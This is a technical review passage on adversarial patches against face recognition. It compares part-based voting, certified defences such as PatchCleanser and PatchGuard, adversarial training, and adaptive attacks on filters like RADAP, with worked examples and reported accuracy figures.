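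The condition also assumes that the clean regions are always matched correctly. Suppose each of the five regions is matched to the right person 80% of the time, independently of the others, and the system needs three votes to accept a match. Without an attack, it accepts the right person 94% of the time. If a patch corrupts two regions, the other three must all be matched correctly, which happens only 51% of the time. The attacker therefore evades recognition in nearly half of attempts, even though $n$ is greater than $2f$.

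Impersonation also becomes easier. If each region wrongly matches a stranger 1% of the time, three or more of the five will do so by chance about once in 100,000 attempts. An attacker who controls two regions needs only one of the other three to match wrongly, which has about a 3% chance. Both probabilities are calculated as if the regions were independent, but real regions are not, since poor lighting can affect them all and an adaptive attacker may be able to make several fail together.

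The система's resistance to a patch also depends on how it combines the scores from different regions. Suppose three clean regions have a similarity of 0.7 to the wearer's file, two corrupted ones have −0.2, and the threshold is 0.4. A system that takes a majority vote accepts the wearer by three to two, but one that averages the scores rejects the wearer because the average is only 0.34. Multiplying probabilities is even more vulnerable, because one corrupted region can give the right person a probability near zero and so bring the whole product near zero. On unobstructed faces, however, Heisele and colleagues found voting slightly less accurate than adding scores, at 87.20%, or multiplying them, at 88.85%.

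Giving some regions more weight changes the condition again. The 2018 human–robot study gave the eyes the most weight, followed by the mouth and then the nose. This makes sense when some regions identify people better than others, but an attacker can then put the patch on the region with the most weight. If the eyes carry half the total weight, patterned glasses alone can prevent a correct majority.

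*Face Recognition using Optimal Representation Ensemble* (2011) reports that once continuous noise covered more than 60% of the image, the accuracy of the ordinary part-based methods fell below 60%, while a more robust version stayed above 90%. This result does not contradict the voting condition, because random noise does not make the corrupted regions agree on a wrong person. An attacker attempting impersonation would try to make them agree.

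A vote that tolerates two corrupted regions may also tolerate two that belong to somebody else, which matters for detecting composite faces.

### Why the regions must be separate before the network sees them

The voting argument works only if a patch on one region cannot change the score of another. An ordinary face recognition network does not meet this requirement, even if a designer reads its internal results region by region.

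Most of these networks process a picture in layers. In a typical layer, the value at each position depends on a 3 by 3 neighbourhood in the layer before. One such layer can see 3 pixels across, two can see 5 and three can see 7. Networks also shrink the picture as they go, so each later step covers more of the original. Take a network with sixteen of these layers that halves the picture's width and height after the fourth, eighth and twelfth. Each layer in the first group adds 2 pixels to the width that a value can depend on. Each layer in the next three groups adds 4, 8 and 16. The final width is

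$$1+4\times(2+4+8+16)=121\text{ pixels}$$

A face image is often 112 pixels wide, so a value near the centre can depend on the whole face. A value labelled "mouth" may therefore change when someone puts a sticker on the forehead.

The simplest solution is to cut out the regions first and run the network on each one separately. The crops must not overlap much, or one patch will appear in several of them. Some provable defences instead use networks whose values each depend on only a small area of the image. Separate crops still rely on a shared step to locate the eyes, nose and mouth, and that step caused about half of the loss in Heisele and colleagues' test with grey rectangles.

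### DeepFace-EMD: comparing two faces region by region

*DeepFace-EMD* (Phan and Nguyen, 2021) compares facial regions without a vote. It first searches a collection of known faces with the usual comparison of whole-face embeddings and keeps the 100 closest photographs. It then reorders them by comparing the faces region by region.

The regions are squares on a grid. Their descriptions come from a late layer of the existing recogniser, which needs no retraining. ArcFace gives 64 regions, CosFace 42 and FaceNet 9.

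The comparison uses the earth mover's distance. Each region in a face has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The system looks for the cheapest way to match all the weight in one face to the weight in the other. If $f_{ij}$ is the weight matched between region $i$ of the new photograph and region $j$ of the one on file, the distance is the smallest possible value of

$$\sum_{i,j} f_{ij}\,(1-\cos(q_i,g_j))$$

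where $q_i$ and $g_j$ are the lists of numbers that describe the two regions.

The weights allow the system to discount a covered region. Suppose a woman in a face mask is compared with two photographs on file, using only the eyes and mouth. The distance to her own photograph is 0.1 for the eyes and 0.9 for the mouth. The distance to a stranger's is 0.5 for the eyes and 0.4 for the mouth. The distance between eyes and a mouth is 1, so the plan with the smallest total distance matches eyes with eyes and mouth with mouth. With equal weights, the total is 0.50 for her own photograph and 0.45 for the stranger's, so the system picks the stranger's. If the eyes have a weight of 0.9 and the mouth 0.1, the totals become 0.18 and 0.49, and the system picks hers.

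The default method gives a region more weight when it resembles the average of the regions in the other face. A plain mask usually looks little like a face, so it gets a low weight. But an impersonation patch is designed to look like the target to the recogniser, so the method could give it a high weight when comparing the wearer with the target.

Phan and Nguyen tested the system on faces with digitally added masks or sunglasses, randomly cropped faces, and faces with faint adversarial noise. Each pair of figures below gives how often the top-ranked photograph showed the right person, before and after reordering.

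| New photograph | ArcFace | CosFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face mask | 96.81% → 99.92% | 98.54% → 99.96% | 77.63% → 96.67% |
| Sunglasses | 51.11% → 54.95% | 45.20% → 49.67% | 21.68% → 25.07% |
| Cropped face | 79.13% → 92.57% | 10.99% → 25.99% | 79.47% → 85.71% |
| Faint adversarial noise | 93.49% → 96.64% | 96.49% → 99.07% | 95.33% → 97.26% |

Reordering helped in every case, but it corrected the smallest share of the remaining errors with sunglasses, which is discouraging for a defence against eyeglass patches. Sunglasses did much more harm than masks in these tests, even though they hide two regions in the five-region vote and a mask hides three. The number of hidden regions is therefore a limited guide to the harm. Sunglasses probably did more because the area around the eyes is especially useful for telling people apart.

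The high scores for masks come from a fairly easy test, because the collection being searched held the unaltered originals, apparently including the photograph from which each masked image was made. On MLFW, another collection of masked faces, ArcFace found the right person 39.79% of the time, and reordering raised this to 48.23%.

The noise test used an existing collection of images designed to fool face recognisers, so the attacker did not know about the reordering step. The collection also included the clean original of each attacked image. Phan and Nguyen did not test adversarial patches.

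Their design would not guarantee that a patch's effect stays in its region, because all the regions pass through one network before the system compares them. The first search also depends on the whole face. If a patch pushes the wearer's photograph out of the closest 100 matches, reordering those matches cannot bring it back.

Whole-face comparison remained useful even in the second step. On ordinary photographs, ArcFace found the right person 98.48% of the time, but reordering by regions alone lowered this to about 95%. Phan and Nguyen therefore weighted the regional distance at 70% and the whole-face distance at 30%. Comparing regions across the entire collection also took about 12 times as long as their two-step search.

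### ROCK: checking how the parts fit together

Li and colleagues' system, ROCK, recognises objects by their parts and by simple rules about how those parts connect. For example, a bird's head should touch its torso. A network first labels each pixel as background or as a particular part, such as a bird's wing or a cat's leg. For each part, ROCK keeps only the largest connected area, which removes stray labelling mistakes. It then checks which parts touch and compares these connections with the rules for each kind of object.

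The score for category $c$ is

$$S_c=\frac{\sum_r N_r\,m_r\,P_r}{\sum_r N_r}$$

Here $N_r$ is how often the connection in rule $r$ appears in the training images, $m_r$ is 1 if the system finds that connection and 0 otherwise, and $P_r$ is the network's total confidence in the pixels of the two parts. Suppose a bird has two rules. The head and torso connect in 80 training images, with a confidence of 50 in the new picture. The torso and wing connect in 20, with a confidence of 30. If the system finds both connections, the score is (80 × 50 + 20 × 30)/100, or 46. An attack that breaks the wing connection lowers it to 40, while one that breaks the head connection lowers it to 6. The rules for common connections therefore influence the score most, whereas votes would all count equally.

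Li and colleagues tested ROCK on datasets of 10 and 125 object categories, and on a simple task of telling faces from bodies. All the attacks added faint noise to the whole image, and five were adaptive. One of these was designed to make the network label every part as background, and another gave each pixel a random label.

On the 10-category collection, ROCK and the ordinary networks all recognised about 80% of clean images. The researchers then tested them with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, which could change each colour value by at most 1 on a 0-to-255 scale. ROCK's accuracy fell to 23.3%, and the best ordinary network's fell to 3.9%. The gap was much smaller when the researchers trained the models on attacked images and allowed changes of up to 8. ROCK then scored 31.7%, and the best ordinary network scored 28.8%.

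The rules contributed to this resistance. In a separate test with changes of at most 1, a network trained to label parts, but without the rules, was right 19.4% of the time. Adding the rules raised this to 27.5% but reduced accuracy on clean images from 84.8% to 81.1%.

ROCK's rules would be little help in identifying a person. Everyone's nose is between their eyes and mouth, so a rule about how these parts connect can distinguish a face from a body but not from another face. A face recogniser would still need to compare what the parts look like, and an adversarial patch attacks that comparison.

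### Recognising an object from a map of its parts

*Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues, 2022) replaced the fixed rules with a small trained classifier. A first network labels the parts of an object, and the classifier then identifies the object using only the resulting map.

The researchers describe two main versions. The first converts the scores at each pixel to values between 0 and 1, then shrinks the map for each part to a 4 by 4 grid. The conversion prevents a few manipulated pixels from outweighing all the others with extremely large scores, which would also be a useful precaution against patches. The second version reduces each part to five numbers that give the network's confidence, the position of the part's centre and its spread in two directions.

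Sitawarin and colleagues trained both stages together on ordinary and attacked images. They used three collections of object images, one of which required only telling people from vehicles. As with ROCK, the attacks added faint noise to the whole image, changing each colour value by at most 8 out of 255. On Part-ImageNet, an ordinary network was right on 90.6% of clean images and 7.7% of attacked ones. The five-number version reached 90.8% and 24.1%. On PASCAL-Part, which had five categories, the 4 by 4 version raised accuracy under attack from 12.6% to 29.9% and was slightly more accurate on clean images.

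The labels showing each part's outline had a different effect from the design itself, mainly improving accuracy on clean images in a test that used another form of training. Trained without them, the five-number version was right on 78.1% of clean images and 39.9% of attacked ones. Adding them raised clean accuracy to 86.5% but left accuracy under attack almost unchanged, at 39.2%.

These results barely test the voting argument, because noise across the whole image can corrupt every part at once, in which case $f$ equals $n$ and no majority of clean parts remains. The models' resistance must come from something else, perhaps from relying more on shape and less on fine texture. Using a map of parts for face recognition would also remove most of what distinguishes one person from another, since the map would give the classifier the position and size of the eyes but not their appearance.

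### Tests on patches and the criticisms of 2026

*Robustness Out of the Box* (2020) tests another kind of part-based model, compositional networks, against adversarial patches. These networks represent an object as an arrangement of parts. In tests on objects, they could detect, locate and ignore patches without training on attacked images. Such training made ordinary networks more resistant, but it helped less than the compositional design. These results are more relevant to patches than those for ROCK or Sitawarin and colleagues' models. However, the attackers had no access to the network's inner workings, and telling a car from a bus is easier than telling two similar people apart.

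The strongest criticism of the newer part models comes from *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which two of ROCK's creators worked on. Li, Liu and colleagues object that researchers had tested ROCK and Sitawarin and colleagues' models only on small collections chosen to suit those models, and that the Part-ImageNet test sorted images into only 11 broad categories. To allow larger tests, they labelled the parts in 100,000 images from 1,000 categories, which took 50 people about 8,000 hours.

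They also argue that these two-stage models need many extra parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. This is hard to reconcile with Sitawarin and colleagues' count of 26.7 million parameters for their model, only 4% more than the 25.6 million in the ordinary network they compared it with.

The criticism of ROCK's rules is more serious. The strongest attacks usually work by measuring how a small change to each pixel would affect the result. ROCK's check for whether two parts touch gives only a yes or no, so most small changes do not alter its result. An attacker has to find a substitute for this step, and a poor substitute can make the attack fail even when the defence is weak. The 2026 paper warns that ROCK's resistance may therefore be overstated. ROCK's creators had tried to address this with their five adaptive attacks and with others that relied only on the system's answers.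 Those tests make the results more credible, but they cannot rule out a better attack. Sitawarin and colleagues avoided the problem by building models in which the effect of small changes can be measured at every step.

The new model in the 2026 paper uses part labels to guide the training of an otherwise conventional network, and the finished model needs no extra parameters or computation. It was more resistant than strong rivals on the full set of 1,000 categories. But it no longer judges each part separately, so the voting argument is no reason to expect it to resist a patch.

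## The case for guarantees and robust training instead

Most filters detect features that patches usually contain, such as sharp edges or dense noise, so an attacker can try to design a patch without them. In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) showed that attackers who took two well-known filters into account could easily defeat them, and argued for defences with a proof that no patch can succeed, whatever it looks like. Other researchers have instead tried to make the recogniser resistant by training it on attacked images.

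Testing a defence against one attack gives only an upper limit on its accuracy, because a better attack might do more damage. A proof gives a lower limit, so a certified accuracy of 60% means the system gets at least 60% of the test images right whatever the attacker prints and wherever the patch goes, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence. However, the proof applies only to patches within the size and shape limits that the defender assumed in advance.

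Certified accuracy is also measured on test images whose right answers are known, so a guard cannot use it to tell whether the system has correctly identified the visitor at the gate.

### Calculating what a patch could do

Chiang and colleagues produced the first certified defence against patches by adapting interval bound propagation to calculate how far a patch could change each number inside a network. For a given patch position, pixels inside the patch can take any value from 0 to 1, and all other pixels stay fixed.

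Suppose a unit in the network's first layer computes $2a-3b+1$, where $a$ is a pixel inside the patch and $b$ is a pixel outside it with a value of 0.2. Since $a$ can be anything from 0 to 1, the result must lie between 0.4 and 2.4. The next layer takes this range as its input and produces ranges of its own. In general, if the inputs have midpoints $c$ and half-widths $r$, a layer with weights $W$ and constants $b$ gives outputs with

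$$\text{midpoints } Wc+b \quad\text{and half-widths } |W|\,r$$

At the end, the method compares the lowest possible score for the right answer with the highest possible score for each wrong one. If the right answer's lowest score is higher than all of these, no pattern at that position can change the result. The method then repeats the calculation for every other position. A 5-by-5-pixel patch has 784 possible positions in a 32-by-32-pixel image.

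The ranges are often much wider than necessary, because the method ignores how the numbers depend on each other. If two units both copy the same patch pixel, the difference between them is always 0, but the method allows anything from −1 to 1. Such errors build up from layer to layer, so the proof can fail even for images whose classification no patch could change.

Chiang and colleagues therefore trained their networks to keep the ranges narrow, which reduced ordinary accuracy. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, certified accuracy against 5 by 5 patches was 62.0% and clean accuracy was 92.9%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the best network had certified accuracy of 30.3% and clean accuracy of 47.8%. The same design apparently reaches about 89% clean accuracy with ordinary training. Training this network on every patch position would have taken almost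 15 days, so the researchers used a sample of positions. They thought the method was unlikely to work on ImageNet, whose photographs are larger and more varied.

They also calculated certified accuracy for other shapes with the same number of pixels, without retraining the networks. On CIFAR-10 it fell only to 29.0% for straight lines and 25.1% for rectangles. On MNIST it fell from 59.7% to 32.4% for lines.

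*Robustness Verification against Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (2026) takes another approach to such proofs, semidefinite relaxation, which replaces a problem too hard to solve exactly with an easier one whose answer still gives a valid limit.

### Covering every possible position

Filters that cover a patch have to find it first, and an attacker can exploit any mistake in the search. *Minority Reports Defense* (McCoyd, Park and colleagues, 2020) avoids this search by covering every possible position in turn.

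Against patches of 5 by 5 pixels, the defence slides a grey square of 7 by 7 pixels across the image, one pixel at a time. On an MNIST image this produces 22 by 22, or 484, covered copies, and the network classifies each of them. Because the square is two pixels wider than the patch, it hides the patch completely at nine neighbouring positions, wherever the patch is, and the attacker cannot influence the network's answers for those nine copies.

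In the simplest version, a block votes for a label only if all nine of its answers agree. If blocks vote for different labels, the system raises an alarm. McCoyd and colleagues tested a more tolerant version, which leaves out the lowest of the network's confidence values in the block, averages the rest and records a vote if the average reaches a threshold.

The proof assumes that every block in the clean image votes for the right label. After an attacker adds a patch, at least one block still does. If any other block votes for a different label, the system raises an alarm. Otherwise, it gives the right answer.

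On CIFAR-10, one setting gave clean accuracy of 92.4% and certified accuracy of 43.8%. A lower threshold raised certified accuracy to 77.6% but reduced clean accuracy to 78.8%, partly because more ordinary images caused alarms. An alarm counts as a success in these certified figures. An alarm may be enough at a staffed gate, where it stops an impersonator and brings a guard. It is less useful to police searching video for a suspect, because it shows that someone is wearing a patch but not who they are.

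*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) describes a method that always gives an answer. By default it uses 36 covers, in six rows of six. If the image is 224 pixels wide and the patch is at most 32, the covers must be 64 pixels wide and start no more than 33 pixels apart. A patch that begins at pixel 32 ends at pixel 63, just inside the first cover, and one that begins at pixel 33 is inside the second. The same applies vertically, so one of the 36 covers always hides the entire patch.

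The system first classifies the image once with each of the 36 covers in place. If all 36 answers agree, it returns that answer. Otherwise, for each answer that differs from the majority, it keeps the cover that produced the answer and adds each of the 36 covers in turn. It returns the first minority answer that stays the same under every added cover. If none does, it returns the majority answer.

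Suppose Anna wears a patch that makes a recogniser identify her as Ben. With 34 of the 36 covers, enough of the patch stays visible that the recogniser still identifies her as Ben. One of the other two hides the whole patch and gives the result Anna, and the other hides part of it and gives Carl. The system tests Carl by adding more covers. One of them hides the rest of the patch and gives Anna, so the system rejects Carl. When it tests Anna, the patch is already hidden, so all 36 results should be Anna, and the system returns her name.

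This is certain to work if the network recognises Anna's clean photograph under every single cover and every pair of covers. There are 36 single covers and 36 × 35/2, or 630, pairs, which makes 666 predictions. If all 666 are correct, no patch within the assumed size can change the answer, for three reasons:

- One cover always hides the patch and gives the right answer, so the first 36 answers cannot all agree on a wrong one.
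- A wrong minority answer always fails the test, because one of the added covers hides the patch and gives the right answer.
- If the right answer is in the minority, it passes the test with the cover that hides the patch, because the system is then looking at a clean photograph under two covers.

The defender makes all 666 predictions only when measuring certified accuracy. In ordinary use, most clean images need 36 predictions, and the system makes 36 more for each minority answer it tests.

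If each of the 666 predictions were correct 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, all of them would be correct for only 51% of images. In practice the predictions are closely related, because an image that is easy to recognise under one cover is usually easy under another. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) explains that PatchCleanser also fine-tunes its network on images with parts covered, to make it less sensitive to missing areas.

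On ImageNet, with a patch covering 2% of the image, PatchCleanser reached a clean accuracy of 83.9% and a certified accuracy of 62.1%. The same network without the defence had a clean accuracy of 84.8%, so the defence lowered it by less than one percentage point. The main drawback was speed, at about 0.67 seconds per image. Using fewer and therefore larger covers reduced this to 0.08 seconds, but certified accuracy dropped to 44.3%.

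Certified accuracy also fell as the assumed patch grew, from 46.1% for a patch covering about 8% of the image to 20.5% for one covering a quarter. In a test on 500 images, allowing for any rectangle up to 1% of the image, instead of only squares, reduced certified accuracy from 68.2% to 49.8%.

*PatchCURE* (2023) extends the method by covering a network's intermediate results as well as the image. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) still describes PatchCleanser as the state of the art for classifiers that give each image one label.

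### Limiting how many votes a patch can reach

The voting argument for facial parts can also be proved if each vote depends only on a small area of the image, called its receptive field. Two defences, clipped BagNet and PatchGuard, use networks built this way.

Take an image 224 pixels wide in which each vote depends on a square of 17 by 17 pixels, with the squares starting 8 pixels apart. There are 26 squares in each direction, or 676 votes. A patch 32 pixels wide can touch at most

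$$\left\lceil\frac{32+17-1}{8}\right\rceil=6$$

squares in each direction, so it can corrupt at most 36 votes. This limit holds whatever pattern the patch contains.

The system also has to limit the strength of each square's vote, or one corrupted square could outweigh all the others. Clipped BagNet does this by clipping the scores. If each square can add between 0 and 1 to an answer's score, a patch that affects 36 squares can take at most 36 points from the right answer and give at most 36 to a wrong one. The right answer is therefore safe if it leads by more than 72 points on the clean image. PatchGuard instead covers parts of the network's internal results that give an answer unusually strong support.

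These networks are fast, but a small square often contains too little information to identify an object. With a 2% patch on ImageNet, Xiang and colleagues measured clean accuracy of 49.5% and certified accuracy of 7.1% for clipped BagNet. The best version of PatchGuard reached 54.6% clean and 26.0% certified accuracy. With only ten categories, certified accuracy rose to 60.9% and 86.7% respectively. Face recognition is probably closer to the harder case, because it is hard to identify someone from a small square of cheek or forehead. Larger regions would be more informative, but a patch would then corrupt a larger share of the votes.

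### Training on patches

A recogniser can also learn to resist patches by practising on them, a method called adversarial training. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* calls it the most popular type of defence. At each step, the defender computes an attack on the current network and then adjusts the network to give the right answer anyway. If $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, $x'$ for an attacked version of an image, $y$ for the right answer and $L$ for the size of the error, the aim is

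$$\min_\theta\ \text{average}\left[\max_{x'} L(f_\theta(x'),y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the worst attack on each image. Nobody can calculate it exactly for a large network, so the defender uses the strongest available attack instead. This does not prove that the network is robust, because a stronger attack may exist.

In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) began by testing networks trained against faint noise across the whole image. They used photographs of ten celebrities and simulated the eyeglass attack of Sharif and colleagues. The most resistant of these networks identified less than 40% of faces correctly under strong eyeglass attacks, and less than 70% in unaltered photographs. With randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the image many times and takes the most common answer, accuracy fell below 20%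 and was often close to zero.

Defense against Occlusion Attacks (DOA) trains a network on images with adversarial patches. For each training photograph, the defender finds the position where a plain grey rectangle, covering about 10% of the image, does the most harm, then fills the rectangle with an adversarial pattern. DOA was much more accurate than the earlier methods against adversarial eyeglasses, even though its training included only rectangles.

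Wu and colleagues also tested randomly placed square patches made to work on many photographs. Each figure below is the percentage of faces identified correctly, by the share of the image the patch covered.

| Training | No patch | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.30 | 80.69 | 41.21 | 19.41 | 9.76 | 5.75 |
| Faint noise | 94.15 | 48.26 | 34.38 | 28.85 | 23.54 | 19.02 |
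| DOA, 100 by 50 rectangles | 99.30 | 98.72 | 97.83 | 97.18 | 81.24 | 24.19 |
| DOA, 70 by 70 squares | 99.41 | 98.37 | 97.29 | 96.53 | 63.23 | 44.14 |

A recogniser trained on faint noise did worse than an ordinarily trained one when patches covered 5% or 10% of the image. DOA lost almost no accuracy when patches covered up to 15%, but its accuracy fell sharply once they were at least twice the size of those used in its training. Resistance therefore depends heavily on whether the training attacks resemble the real ones.

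The test was also fairly easy, since the system had to distinguish only ten people, all of whom were in its training data. A pattern made for many photographs and placed at random is usually weaker than one fitted to a particular photograph and position.

### PatchCleanser and DOA on a hundred faces

Liu, Shen and colleagues also ran PatchCleanser and DOA in their 100-person test of RADAP. The figures below give the percentage of faces identified correctly.

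| Attack | PatchCleanser | DOA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.70 | 80.07 |
| Sticker, evasion | 63.21 | 24.58 |
| Sticker, impersonation | 68.10 | 63.73 |
| Eyeglasses, evasion | 5.18 | 3.15 |
| Eyeglasses, impersonation | 30.69 | 29.21 |
| Face mask, evasion | 0.44 | 1.20 |

RADAP without its grid kept accuracy above 91% in the sticker and eyeglass evasion tests, but only against an attacker who did not know about the filter. PatchCleanser and DOA gave almost no protection against the eyeglasses. A larger recogniser did not help, as PatchCleanser's accuracy with eyeglasses was at most 2.08% on three other recognisers.

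This does not contradict PatchCleanser's proof, which applies only to patches that fit under one of its covers. Liu, Shen and colleagues do not say what patch size they set up the covers for. If no cover could hide the frames, part of the pattern would remain visible in every copy, and all 36 answers could be the same wrong person.

Larger covers would restore the guarantee but hide much more of the face. If the frames are 80 pixels wide and 25 high in a 112 by 112 image, PatchCleanser's formula for 36 covers requires each cover to be 85 pixels wide and 39 high, about a quarter of the image. Two covers can hide more than half of the image, including both eyes and the mouth, and the recogniser would still have to identify the person for the photograph to be certified. Covers shaped like the frames would hide much less, but the attacker could then choose another shape.

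DOA did far worse here than in its creators' tests. The system had ten times as many people to tell apart, and the attacker fitted each pattern to a particular photograph. Those differences may not fully explain the result, since Wu and colleagues also reported clear gains against adversarial eyeglasses. Liu, Shen and colleagues were promoting a competing method, so they had less reason to tune DOA well. Poor tuning may partly explain why DOA's clean accuracy was about nine points below that of an undefended recogniser.

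The figures for PatchCleanser could also be too high. Liu, Shen and colleagues report exactly the same results whether or not the attacker knows about the defence, which suggests that they reused the original attack instead of designing one against the covers. The 63.21% accuracy for stickers was therefore measured against one attack, and a better one might lower it. They do not give a certified figure, which is the only kind that would rule that out.

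### Certifying a similarity instead of a name

The proofs described so far guarantee that the system outputs the correct label, which is enough for a closed-set system. For an open-set system, a proof has to bound how much a patch can change a similarity score. The wearer's similarity to their own file must stay at or above the threshold $T$ to prevent evasion, and their similarity to the target must stay below $T$ to prevent impersonation.

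Suppose a system scores five separate regions, limits each score to between 0 and 1 and takes the average. On a clean photograph, each region scores 0.7 against the wearer's file and 0.1 against a stranger's. A patch that corrupts one region can at worst lower the wearer's average to 2.8/5, or 0.56, and raise the stranger's to 1.4/5, or 0.28. Any threshold between these values prevents the wearer from either evading recognition or being identified as the stranger.

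If the patch corrupts two regions, the wearer's average can fall to 0.42 and the stranger's can rise to 0.46. A threshold of 0.4 still guarantees that the system accepts the wearer but no longer rules out impersonation, whereas a threshold of 0.5 prevents impersonation but may cause the system to reject the wearer. No threshold can guarantee both, even though the correct name would still win a majority in a closed-set vote with the same patch.

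A defender could adapt PatchCleanser by treating "match" and "no match" as the two labels for a pair of photographs. The proof would then require the wearer's similarity to their own file to reach $T$ under all 666 combinations of covers. Protection against impersonation would require the wearer's similarity to the target to stay below $T$ under all 666. Raising $T$ would make the second condition easier to meet but the first harder.

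Interval bounds could in principle also be used, but they would have to limit the embedding's length as well as its individual numbers, because cosine similarity divides by that length.

Xiang and colleagues tested PatchCleanser on six image datasets, none designed for face recognition. Wang and colleagues list it among the certified defences relevant to face recognition, but describe its guarantee as applying to image classification. Liu, Shen and colleagues left PatchCleanser and DOA out of their open-set comparison. *Robust Face Verification via Disentangled Representations* (2020) applies adversarial training to face verification and tests it on people absent from the training data, but this approach provides no certificate.

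The proofs also assume that a patch leaves every pixel outside it unchanged, but in face recognition, a patch that shifts the detected landmarks by even a few pixels alters the alignment of the whole image. A guarantee for the complete system would have to cover the detection and alignment steps.

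## Whether filters survive an attacker who knows about them

Researchers have tested most filters against patches designed without taking the filter into account. RADAP, the filter with a segmenter trained on faces, did well against these. But an attacker who knows about a filter can search for a pattern that still works after filtering, and most filters then fail. RADAP with its grid step reportedly holds up, though its creators ran that test themselves and their attack may have been too weak.

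### How a filter becomes part of the target

An attacker usually computes a patch in many small steps. At each step, the attacker measures how a slight change to each pixel of the patch would alter the system's score, then changes the pixels in whichever direction helps. These measurements make up the score's gradient. (The gradient in Local Gradients Smoothing is something else, the contrast between neighbouring pixels.)

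A filter that changes the picture smoothly does not stop this process. If $D$ is the filtered value of a pixel $x$ and $f$ is the recogniser's score, the effect of the pixel on the score is the product of two effects:

$$\frac{df}{dx}=\frac{df}{dD}\times\frac{dD}{dx}$$

Suppose the filter halves a patch pixel's brightness, and each unit of brightness that reaches the recogniser lowers the wearer's similarity by 0.04. Each unit in the patch then lowers it by only 0.02. An attacker who knows about the filter can treat it as one more layer of the network, so they still know which way to change the pixel and can make up the difference with larger changes elsewhere.

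Many filters also contain steps whose output does not change smoothly, such as JPEG's rounding. If JPEG divides each stripe's strength by 20 before rounding, strengths of 87, 88 and 89 all come back as 80. A small change therefore has no effect, so the gradient is zero and an attack that follows it stalls. The attacker can still alter the filtered picture with a larger change, even where the gradient is zero, because a strength of 91 comes back as 100.

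Blocked gradients can therefore make a weak defence look strong. When a standard attack fails against such a filter, the filter may have neutralised the patch, or it may only have blocked the gradient needed to find a better one. Researchers often test for this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real filter to get the score but replaces the step that blocks the gradient with a smooth substitute when calculating the gradient. For JPEG, the substitute can be a function that leaves the picture unchanged, since a compressed photograph looks much like the original. As with ROCK's rules, a poor substitute can make the attack fail, so surviving one BPDA attack doesn't prove that the defence is strong.

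One way to check an adaptive attack is to compare it with an ordinary attack, made without knowledge of the filter. An attacker who knows about the filter can always use the patch that an unaware attacker would have made, so accuracy under the adaptive attack should never be higher than under the ordinary one. If it is, the adaptive attack missed patches that would have worked better.

### Two early filters on photographs of objects

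Chiang and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on Local Gradients Smoothing, which darkens areas of sharp contrast, and Digital Watermarking, which covers clusters of influential pixels. They used the same ImageNet classifiers as the original papers and first roughly reproduced the published results with an attacker unaware of the filter. As in the original tests, the patch could go only in a corner of the image. Each pair of figures gives the accuracy with an unaware attacker and then with an adaptive one.

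| Patch size in pixels | Local Gradients Smoothing | Digital Watermarking |
|---|---|---|
| 42 by 42 | 78% → 14% | 56% → 13% |
| 52 by 52 | 75% → 5% | 49% → 8% |
| 60 by 60 | 71% → 3% | 45% → 5% |

The smallest of these patches covered about 2% of the image. An attacker who could place it over the object would presumably have done even more damage.

Chiang and colleagues attacked the two filters differently. For Digital Watermarking, they used BPDA and treated the filter as if it left the picture unchanged. Naseer and colleagues had claimed that Local Gradients Smoothing resists BPDA, so Chiang and colleagues included the smoothing formula itself in the gradient calculation, and the filter failed against this attack. The filter's choice of which blocks to darken is a yes-or-no decision with no useful gradient, but the amount of darkening changes smoothly, which gave the attack a usable gradient.

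### RADAP's adaptive test on faces

Liu and colleagues tested RADAP and several older filters against an attacker with full knowledge of both the recogniser and the filter, again using the 100-person system and evasion attacks. Each pair of figures gives the percentage of faces identified correctly, first with an attacker unaware of the filter and then with one who adapts to it.

| Filter | Eyeglasses | Sticker | Face mask | Irregular blobs |
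|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 29.96 → 1.33 | 32.44 → 2.94 | 0.02 → 0.00 | 14.19 → 7.29 |
| Local Gradients Smoothing | 47.26 → 18.09 | 60.75 → 25.11 | 13.35 → 0.00 | 22.40 → 9.53 |
| Segment and Complete | 30.76 → 14.42 | 90.66 → 88.88 | 79.24 → 69.83 | 21.83 → 26.29 |
| RADAP without its grid | 91.39 → 16.45 | 92.55 → 71.90 | 87.46 → 4.61 | 78.86 → 26.40 |
| RADAP with its grid | 84.72 → 82.85 | 91.28 → 91.15 | 83.55 → 81.81 | 69.79 → 69.75 |

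Without its grid, RADAP lost about 75 percentage points with eyeglasses and 83 with face masks. Its segmenter is a neural network, so an attacker can fool it in the same way as the recogniser. A single pattern can both evade the segmenter and mislead the recogniser with whatever remains visible.

Segment and Complete did worse than RADAP without its grid against attackers who didn't know about the defence, but much better against those who did when the patch was a sticker or a face mask. The advantage probably comes from its completion step, which can still cover a whole square sticker when an attacker hides half of it from the segmenter.

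### The split-and-fill step

RADAP's grid step, which Liu and colleagues call split-and-fill, gives similar protection without assuming a particular shape. It divides the 112 by 112 pixel image into 64 cells of 14 by 14 pixels and counts the pixels in each cell that the segmenter has flagged. If the count is more than 14, about 7% of the cell, the filter covers the whole cell; otherwise it discards the flags and leaves the cell uncovered.

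Suppose a piece of eyeglass frame four pixels wide runs straight across a cell, filling 56 of its pixels. Without the grid, every pixel the attacker hides from the segmenter stays visible to the recogniser, so hiding half of them leaves the attacker 28 usable pixels. With the grid, the segmenter still flags the other 28, and because that is more than 14, the filter covers the entire cell. To gain anything there, the attacker has to hide at least 42 of the 56 pixels.

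When attackers didn't know about the filter, the grid lowered accuracy with eyeglass patches by almost 7 points, probably for two reasons. It covers ordinary face as well as the patch, and in the example it covers 140 pixels of face to remove 56 pixels of frame. It can also discard correct detections where only the edge of a patch reaches into a cell. In the open-set test, the grid lowered the share of genuine pairs that the ArcMob recogniser accepted from 83.93% to 73.10%.

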